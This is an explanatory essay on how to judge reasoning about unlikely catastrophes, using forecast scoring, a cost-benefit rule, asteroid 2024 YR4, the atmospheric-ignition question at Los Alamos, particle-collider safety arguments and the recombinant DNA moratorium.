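# Does reasoning about unlikely AI catastrophes improve decisions or distort them?

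## How to judge reasoning about rare disasters

Some communities study disasters that have never happened and that most people think improbable. Physicists in the 1940s calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Astronomers track asteroids that will almost certainly miss the Earth. More recently, researchers and philosophers have studied the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation. Such an outcome is a tail scenario, meaning one that is far from what people expect and seems improbable to them but would have very large consequences. The word "tail" comes from statistics, where the tails are the thin ends of a probability distribution. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) follows common practice in defining extreme events as observations in the tails.

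The worst tail scenarios are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the AI debate, a person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Many people in the debate put theirs at 10% or far higher, so for them an AI catastrophe is not a low-probability event.

Defenders of reasoning about rare disasters hold that some disasters would leave no chance to learn from experience, so people must think about them beforehand. Critics reply that nobody can check the estimates, and that a frightening story can lead people to spend heavily on protection they don't need. Either side may be right in a given case, and three tests help to tell which.

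1. **Was the probability well judged on the evidence of the time?** Hindsight does not count. Someone who gave a disaster 2% and then saw it happen may have reasoned well, and someone who gave it zero and saw nothing may have reasoned badly. What matters is whether people used the base rate (how often events of that kind have happened in the past) where one existed, how good their argument was where none did, and whether they admitted how unsure they were.
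2. **Did the action taken do more good than harm?** The harm includes delay, side effects and lost benefits as well as money. The good includes protection against a disaster that could have come, even if it did not.
3. **Did the community revise its view when evidence came in?** This applies to upward revisions as much as to downward ones.

Direct evidence links frequent revision to good judgement. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe four years of forecasting tournaments, funded from 2011 to 2015 by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers in their Good Judgment Project estimated the probabilities of more than 500 political and economic events. How often a person updated was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. The top 2%, whom the project named superforecasters, stayed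 accurate year after year. But news about these events arrived constantly. A community that studies an unprecedented disaster may wait years for relevant evidence, so a steady opinion is less of a fault there.

### Why a track record says little about rare events

The obvious way to check forecasters is to compare their numbers with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten. But calibration alone is a weak standard, as *Calibeating* (2022) shows with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are essentially perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people know which days it will rain.

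The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. Brier's example used ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. They scored 0.19 on this scale, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe, a property statisticians call propriety.

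All this works when events are common enough to count. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 5% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen. The second person gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.999 and the first gave it 0.95, a ratio of about 1.05. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by 51 to 49. After 20 independent alarms of this kind without a disaster, the ratio is about 2.7, and the onlooker should think the second person 73% likely to be right. That is some evidence, but if 5% had been exactly right every time, there would still have been a 36% chance of no disaster in 20 alarms. A single disaster, however, would shift the odds towards the first person by a factor of 50.

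A list of feared disasters that never came is much weaker evidence against the people who feared them than it looks. Each miss counts at least a little against them, and how much depends on the probability they gave. Twenty failed alarms at 50% each would be damning, since a sound forecaster would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20. That figure assumes the alarms were independent. If the same people based all 20 on the same mistaken premise, the misses count as something closer to one.

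Even 10,000 trials, more than anyone will ever have of a pandemic or a new weapon, can be too few to show which of two forecasts is better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared a forecast of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake with one of 1 in 3,000 across 10,000 cells of space and time. It judged one forecast better only when the difference in scores was larger than chance could readily explain. When 1 in 1,000 was the true figure, an average of ten cells had an earthquake, but more than twelve were needed to establish that the higher forecast was better. The result was undecided 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

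The choice of score also matters more for rare events. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event whose true chance is 1 in 1,000. On average, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score than one who gives it 1 in 400, because zero is closer to the true chance in absolute terms. Jewson considers this result wrong and would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, under which a forecast of zero gets the worst possible score if the event happens. Because that score has no lower limit, a handful of observations can determine the overall result. According to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), practitioners often rely on measures whose behaviour for very rare events remains poorly understood.

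The public usually examines forecasts only after a catastrophe. Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect of this with 10,000 observations and a deliberately bad "extremist" forecaster, who always predicts a value far too high. Over all the cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best possible forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. If people check forecasts only when calamity strikes, predicting calamity every time becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues also cite the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and they won acquittal only in 2015. In the days before the earthquake, one model's estimate of the chance of a strong shock near the town was roughly 1 in 1,000. Examining only the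 scares that came to nothing is just as misleading, because it makes whoever dismissed them look wise.

### When a small chance justifies a large cost

Since outcomes settle so little, the decision has to be judged by what people could know when they made it. A precautionary measure is a costly step that someone takes against a harm before there is proof that it will occur. Let the harm have probability p and cause a loss L, and let the measure cost C and remove a fraction r of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected bill is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The measure is therefore worth taking when

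p × r × L > C,

or, put another way, when p is greater than C / (r × L). Weather services have long used the version in which the measure works completely. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the case of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents: the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing, and failure would cost $5 billion. Strengthening the dam costs $40 million and would remove 80% of the loss. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 billion, or $80 million. That is twice the cost, so the work is worth doing even though the dam would very probably have stood anyway. A government with 100 such dams would spend $4 billion on the work and could expect two failures, in which the work would save a total of $8 billion. Strengthening the other 98 dams would not have been a mistake, even though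 critics could call each case a false alarm, meaning a warning that led to costly action against a harm that would not have come.

The break-even probability for the dam is 1%. At 5%, the case for strengthening it is very strong. At 0.1%, strengthening it would waste money, since the expected saving is only $4 million. Rare disasters are hard to judge because two forecasters may disagree by enough to change the decision, even though decades of experience would hardly show which of them is more accurate.

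The rule depends on good estimates of its inputs. C has to cover all of the measure's downsides, including any new dangers it creates. For an unprecedented disaster, r may be harder to estimate than p, because nobody has seen the remedy work. The rule also fails if L is infinite. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, point out that treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad implies spending without limit to prevent it, while any finite loss can become negligible in the calculation if the probability is small enough.

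### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An asteroid impact is a rare disaster whose probability people can compute and watch change. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found that it might strike the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region, according to *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), from the European Space Agency (ESA). By late January the probability had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a United Nations-backed group of observatories, had agreed in advance to issue a warning. The network issued one on 29 January. The figures then changed as follows, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and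 ESA's updates.

| Date in 2025 | NASA and IAWN | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 27–29 January | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 20–21 February | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| 23–25 February | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The rise to 3.1%, the highest figure NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger, did not mean that anyone had made an error. The observations give a region of possible positions for the asteroid on the possible impact date in 2032, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that region that the Earth fills. As ESA explained on the day of the peak, better measurements shrink the region, so the Earth's share grows as long as the Earth remains inside it.

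In a simplified example with round numbers, the asteroid's possible positions form a strip 80 Earth-widths long and are all equally likely, so the chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. New observations then cut the strip to 32 widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, about 3.1%, and if it is outside, the chance falls to zero. Before the observations, the first result had a 40% chance and the second 60%, so the expected probability afterwards was still 1.25% (40% of 1 in 32). A sound probability can rise, but nobody can know beforehand that it will. ESA did write on 6 February, when its figure was 1.8%, that the number should first rise and then fall if the asteroid followed the pattern of earlier ones. But that pattern holds for the asteroids that make the news, and those whose probability falls at the first good measurement rarely do.

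A few nights of observations sharply lowered the estimated probability of impact. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon stopped new observations from about 9 to 15 February, by which time the asteroid had become too faint for all but large telescopes. The Very Large Telescope in Chile, the two Gemini telescopes and the Keck Observatory in Hawaii then supplied most of the measurements that excluded an impact. Similarly, in late 2004 the estimated impact probability for the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly reached almost 3%, until astronomers found it in archived images taken three months before its discovery.

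The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which plans space missions against asteroids, met on 5 and 6 February, while the figure stood above 1%. Its threshold for becoming active was an impact chance above 1% and an asteroid larger than 50 metres. According to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the members concluded that it was too early for immediate action and kept monitoring the asteroid. By the cost rule this was sensible, because impact was nearly eight years away, telescope time was cheap, and a few more weeks of observation could be expected to settle most of the question. The drawbacks of waiting would have grown in April, when astronomers expected to lose sight of the asteroid until 2028.

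The episode passes all three tests. Three centres calculated the probability independently, the response was in proportion, and the published figures rose and fell within days as evidence came in. The miss hardly confirms the 3.1%, because a 3% forecast and a 0.1% forecast both make a miss very likely. Confidence in the number rests on the physics of orbits, which astronomers test whenever they point a telescope at the place where an asteroid ought to be. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope, which has a very small field of view, found 2024 YR4 where the orbit calculations had placed it. The observations removed what ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) calls a lingering 4% chance of a collision with the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculates that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres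 and excludes any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years.

### What people do with small probabilities

Hardly any other feared disaster has equations this good or new data every clear night. Without these, people rely on judgement, and psychologists have found that people misjudge small probabilities in more than one direction.

Perfors and Van Dam summarise a large body of earlier work, which found that people give small probabilities too much weight when they read them as a description and too little when they learn them from experience. The second error occurs partly because most people never encounter a rare event. About 1 in 10,000 motorcyclists dies in an accident, so most people never know a victim and would judge from experience that the risk is zero, while the few who do know one will guess far too high. Both errors are likely with a technological disaster, because the people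 who work with the technology every day have years of uneventful experience, while outsiders have a description of the worst case.

Emotion can also distort judgments of risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is when the outcome arouses strong feeling. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews a related mechanism. Strong emotion makes an event easier to recall, and people assume that what they recall easily is common. Roy-Stang and Davies expect headlines about killer machines to increase fear of AI. They also note an opposite effect, that people may underrate the danger of extinction because nobody can remember one. The paper applies general findings to AI and proposes experiments, but it does not measure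 how strong either effect is among people who build or regulate AI.

The way a risk is presented also affects how likely it seems. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, found that estimates of the probability of human extinction changed greatly with the format of the question. Adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, although it can only make the story less probable. This is a concern with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development from 2025.

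Perfors and Van Dam's own experiment is the closest to the subject. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and a choice between two gambles. In one group, the safer gamble carried no danger, while the riskier one paid more on average but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out all the points. In the other group, both gambles could wipe out everything, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the safer one and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one. In both groups, the payoffs made the riskier gamble the better bet for people with fewer than 5,000 points and the worse bet for people with more.

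The choices did not follow that pattern. People leaned slightly towards the safe gamble when only the other one could end in disaster, but a clear majority took the riskier gamble when both could. They seem to have noticed whether a disaster was possible but, when both gambles carried one, to have ignored the fifteenfold difference in risk and looked at the winnings. The number of points they could lose had no detectable effect. A second experiment, with 485 new participants, made the disasters ten times more likely, so that the safer gamble was now much the better choice for everyone. People's preference still flipped to the riskier gamble when both could end in disaster.

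People became somewhat more cautious when asked to set a policy for 2,000 rounds, but fewer than a fifth in either group chose to switch gambles as their points changed. The repetition should have mattered a lot to them, because over 2,000 rounds a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per round adds up to about 18%, and a 15 in 10,000 chance adds up to about 95%.

The stakes were well under a dollar, so the results cannot show how anyone would treat a real catastrophe, but they suggest that the framing of a choice can matter more than the odds. Perfors and Van Dam give vaccination as an example. A parent who sees a tiny risk in a vaccine and none in doing nothing is in the position of the first group and may refuse. Pointing out that refusal has its own risk puts the parent in the position of the second group. The parent then gives the benefits more weight, but may also overlook a real difference between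 the two risks.

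## Could an experiment destroy the world? Atomic tests and particle colliders

Physicists have twice had to ask whether an experiment of their own might destroy the planet, first in 1942, when they were planning the atomic bomb, and again from the late 1990s, as two new particle colliders neared completion. Unlike the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4, these risks came from human choices and could be avoided by not running the experiments. Both decisions rested on calculations that nobody could safely test by trial.

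### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller hoped to use a bomb's heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the air.

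In an interview published in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem, found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the danger had looked real only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

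Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at extremely high temperatures, where they collide fast enough. For the reaction to sustain itself, fusion must also release energy faster than the hot air loses it, and the hot region must be large enough for the particles from each fusion to stop inside it and heat more nitrogen.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report that stayed classified until 1973. For each temperature, they calculated how much energy fusion would produce per nitrogen nucleus, using the density of the nitrogen, the rate of fusion and the energy released by each fusion. They compared this with the main energy loss, radiation. In very hot air, electrons break free of their atoms and give off high-energy light as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this light, so the energy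 escapes.

Nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction, so the three physicists chose inputs that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every collision with enough energy led to fusion, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any of the likely reactions could give. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, as *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* explains in its detailed account of the report. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. That ratio fell to 1.6 at about 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as the report assumed, which would about double the ratio.

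A factor of 1.6 is small, but no bomb could bring the air near that temperature. The particles from a fusion would travel about 57 metres, so a sphere of air of that radius would have to reach 100 billion degrees. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and LA-602 estimated that at most 1% would. The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, fell short of the energy needed by a factor of about 100 million. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around a bomb of that time reached about a million degrees. By LA-602's figures, a reaction that did start would die out within a few hundred metres, because electrons in a large hot region lose even more energy to the light passing through it.

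The report's last page was more cautious. It allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report came out a year after Trinity, so it cannot show by itself what the physicists knew when they ran the test. Bethe said that earlier calculations by Konopinski had made the matter "absolutely clear" by then. But Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Fermi had jokingly offered bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, recalled thinking for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire when he saw the flash.

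The Manhattan Project's scientists raised the possibility that they might ignite the atmosphere, checked it and rejected it about three years before the test, although their confidence rested on theory. The story has since entered the debate about AI, where Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. The historical evidence does not support his account.

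### The figure of three in a million

Many accounts add that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's account that calculation then "proved the figures slightly less" and the work continued.

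There are good reasons to doubt this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 compares energy gained and lost but gives no probability of ignition. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Retellings also differ on the number, which Horgan gives as one in three million. However, Teller told Web of Stories that later work had raised the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", so at least one participant did talk in such terms, though loosely and long afterwards.

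If Compton did set that limit, it was not strict. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory looked at the question again and agreed. In 1979 two of them, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

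### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe was right about the physics, but a proof that something is impossible gives certainty only if it contains no mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed this point as a formula. They use the term "probability of argument failure" for the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so

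P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. The reader still needs P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues also set this at 1 in 1,000 for their example. The case where the argument is sound then adds 0.999 in a billion to the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument. For a danger that the report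 puts at 10%, the same correction would hardly change the estimate.

The total depends heavily on the number that is hardest to know. The examples below change only that number and keep the same report and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
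| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

There is some evidence about how likely a flaw is. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospitals make dose errors in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These error rates come from other kinds of work, and many such errors don't change a paper's conclusion. Still, the rates make it hard to believe that any long calculation has only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a mistake.

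An argument can also be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody knew then that radioactivity supplied more heat. Ord and colleagues therefore consider separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct.

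Their most striking case of a failed model came from Los Alamos. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel. The designers had expected the rest, lithium-7, to add nothing, but it released more energy than the lithium-6 did. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

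The designers of Castle Bravo knew more about fusion than the 1942 group and had worked much longer on their calculation, yet they made a serious error. Ord therefore doubts that the earlier group had brought the chance of a major mistake below 1%. But the Bravo team was trying to predict a yield accurately, while LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger. An unforeseen reaction that multiplied the energy by 2.5 would have eliminated the paper's safety margin of 1.6 at 100 billion degrees, but it would have made almost no difference to the factor of 100 million by which Trinity fell short of heating enough air. So the ignition argument could have contained a serious error and still have been right about the danger.

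### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Two colliders caused public alarm: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

One fear was that a collider would produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical material called strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble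 of lower-energy space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Most of the concern about the LHC was over microscopic black holes, which might grow inside the Earth if they did not evaporate as theory predicts.

The main reply was that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Moon, the Earth's atmosphere and the stars, many of them with far more energy than any collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made this argument about vacuum decay in 1983. Bethe had made a similar argument in 1946, when he reasoned that if the elements in air and water could react explosively at up to 20 million degrees, they would already have done so in the stars. He called this supplementary evidence because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

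The argument has a gap for strangelets. Anything created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon keeps moving fast, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave its products moving slowly, and slow strangelets are more likely to react with the matter around them. In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, some of those stars would explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how common dangerous strangelets can be. They calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. In the laboratory's own review, published in 2000, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and colleagues noted that predictions of strange matter's stability and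 charge varied widely between models.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that the published bounds were not tight enough for such stakes. With 6.5 billion people alive, a 2 in a billion chance each year of destroying the world would mean 13 expected deaths a year. This is an upper bound, and the true figure may be zero, but few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that might kill 13 people a year in ordinary accidents. Kent also found mistakes in how different versions of the 1999 paper stated the probabilities.

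Ord and colleagues added that the 1999 argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound the argument was supposed to establish.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument based on the Earth's survival. Observers can live only on planets that have survived, so they could conclude that planets are safe even if most had been destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when planets form. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed comparatively late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. RHIC had by then been running for five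 years with a safety case that relied on the flawed argument, but the corrected bound on the risk was lower than the old one.

### How much a second argument helps

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. They first showed that several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes decay almost at once. If that were wrong, the black holes would probably also keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have been making similar charged black holes throughout the Earth's history, and the Earth would have trapped them, so its survival would show that they were harmless. Finally, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast black holes would grow if they were both stable and neutral. These would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime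 to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the earlier guess of a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when the reasoning fails, the second argument reduces the risk from failure from one in a million to one in a billion. But arguments by the same authors on the same subject are seldom fully independent. If the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the risk falls only to one in ten million. Giddings and Mangano's arguments are at least partly independent, since the ages of white dwarfs do not depend on whether black holes evaporate.

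Ord and colleagues praised this design but were not satisfied. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument was flawed, the probability of catastrophe would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

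That conclusion is too pessimistic about what remains when an argument fails. P(X|not A) should reflect everything else people know. A mistake in one chapter of a black-hole paper would not invalidate the evidence from cosmic rays, and the flaw Tegmark and Bostrom found shows that a safety argument can fail without the danger being any greater. The formula is most useful as a warning against taking a figure like one in a billion at face value. It cannot establish how large the real risk is, because someone has to guess the most important term.

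Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answered that no known mechanism makes dropping the pencil more dangerous than holding it, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. Colliders differ because physicists had published specific ways a collision might do harm. Their answer helps less when someone can describe a mechanism but has no evidence for it, a difficulty that also arises in expected-value arguments about AI.

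### What the reviews cost and whether they could stop anything

The reviews took little work. Teller recalled that not much more than half a dozen people worked with him on ignition and related questions, and two physicists wrote the main analysis of black holes at the LHC. Under the cost rule, even a remote danger to everyone alive easily justifies a few months of a few people's time. Not running the experiments would have been a far greater sacrifice. In 1942 it might have let Germany build the bomb first, and in the 2000s it would have meant giving up the research the colliders were built for.

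It is less certain whether a bad result would have stopped the work. According to the record, Compton thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests that he would have stopped it. But wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and everyone who checked the calculation wanted the bomb to work. Ord sees a risk of motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for other reasons. He suggests that the project could have told one team to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently.

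The collider reviews were public, so outsiders such as Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find mistakes in them, but the reviews had little visible influence over whether the colliders ran. In 2008 Ord and colleagues wrote that somebody still had to decide how many expected deaths would be acceptable, and that the LHC would very likely go ahead without further analysis. The asteroid network, by contrast, had agreed on its 1% threshold before 2024 YR4 was discovered. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but that is weak evidence about risks this small.

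Given the evidence they had, the physicists of 1942 judged the danger well. They checked it with little effort and changed their minds quickly, although nobody outside the project could check whether their confidence was justified. The collider physicists did nearly as well and corrected their errors in public, but they claimed more precision than their arguments supported and began running RHIC before anyone had found the flaw in its safety case.

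## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules for modified crops

The collider physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence of safety. The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s knew of no comparable evidence, so they paused some of their own experiments, set rules for the rest and relaxed most of those rules within about five years. European governments later took similar precautions against genetically modified crops, and most of these are still in force.

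Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. An enzyme cuts each piece at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to other ends cut by the same enzyme. A biologist can use these ends to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the plasmid, including the foreign gene, as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

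In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

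A cancer epidemic would have required several steps. Someone would have to swallow the bacteria, which would have to survive in the gut or pass their new genes to bacteria that could. The viral DNA would have to get into human cells and cause cancer there, and the bacteria would have to spread to other people. Nobody had good estimates of how likely most of these steps were.

SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, which provided some evidence about the virus itself. At a meeting that Berg helped organise in January 1973, experts reported no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine. This finding was less reassuring about a bacterium that might live in the gut and copy the viral genes for years.

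Participants at the same meeting disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the victims could be people with no part in the research. An epidemic could kill far more people, and even a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that killed a million would mean ten expected deaths.

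### From the moratorium to the NIH guidelines

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen greatly simplified gene splicing. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), researchers began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some had given no thought to the dangers of what they planned. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and Watson, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment in a published letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

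The letter acknowledged that the concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Like AI companies that withhold their own models, the signatories restricted their own work before anyone had shown that it did harm. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that all scientists observed the moratorium, although some disagreed with it.

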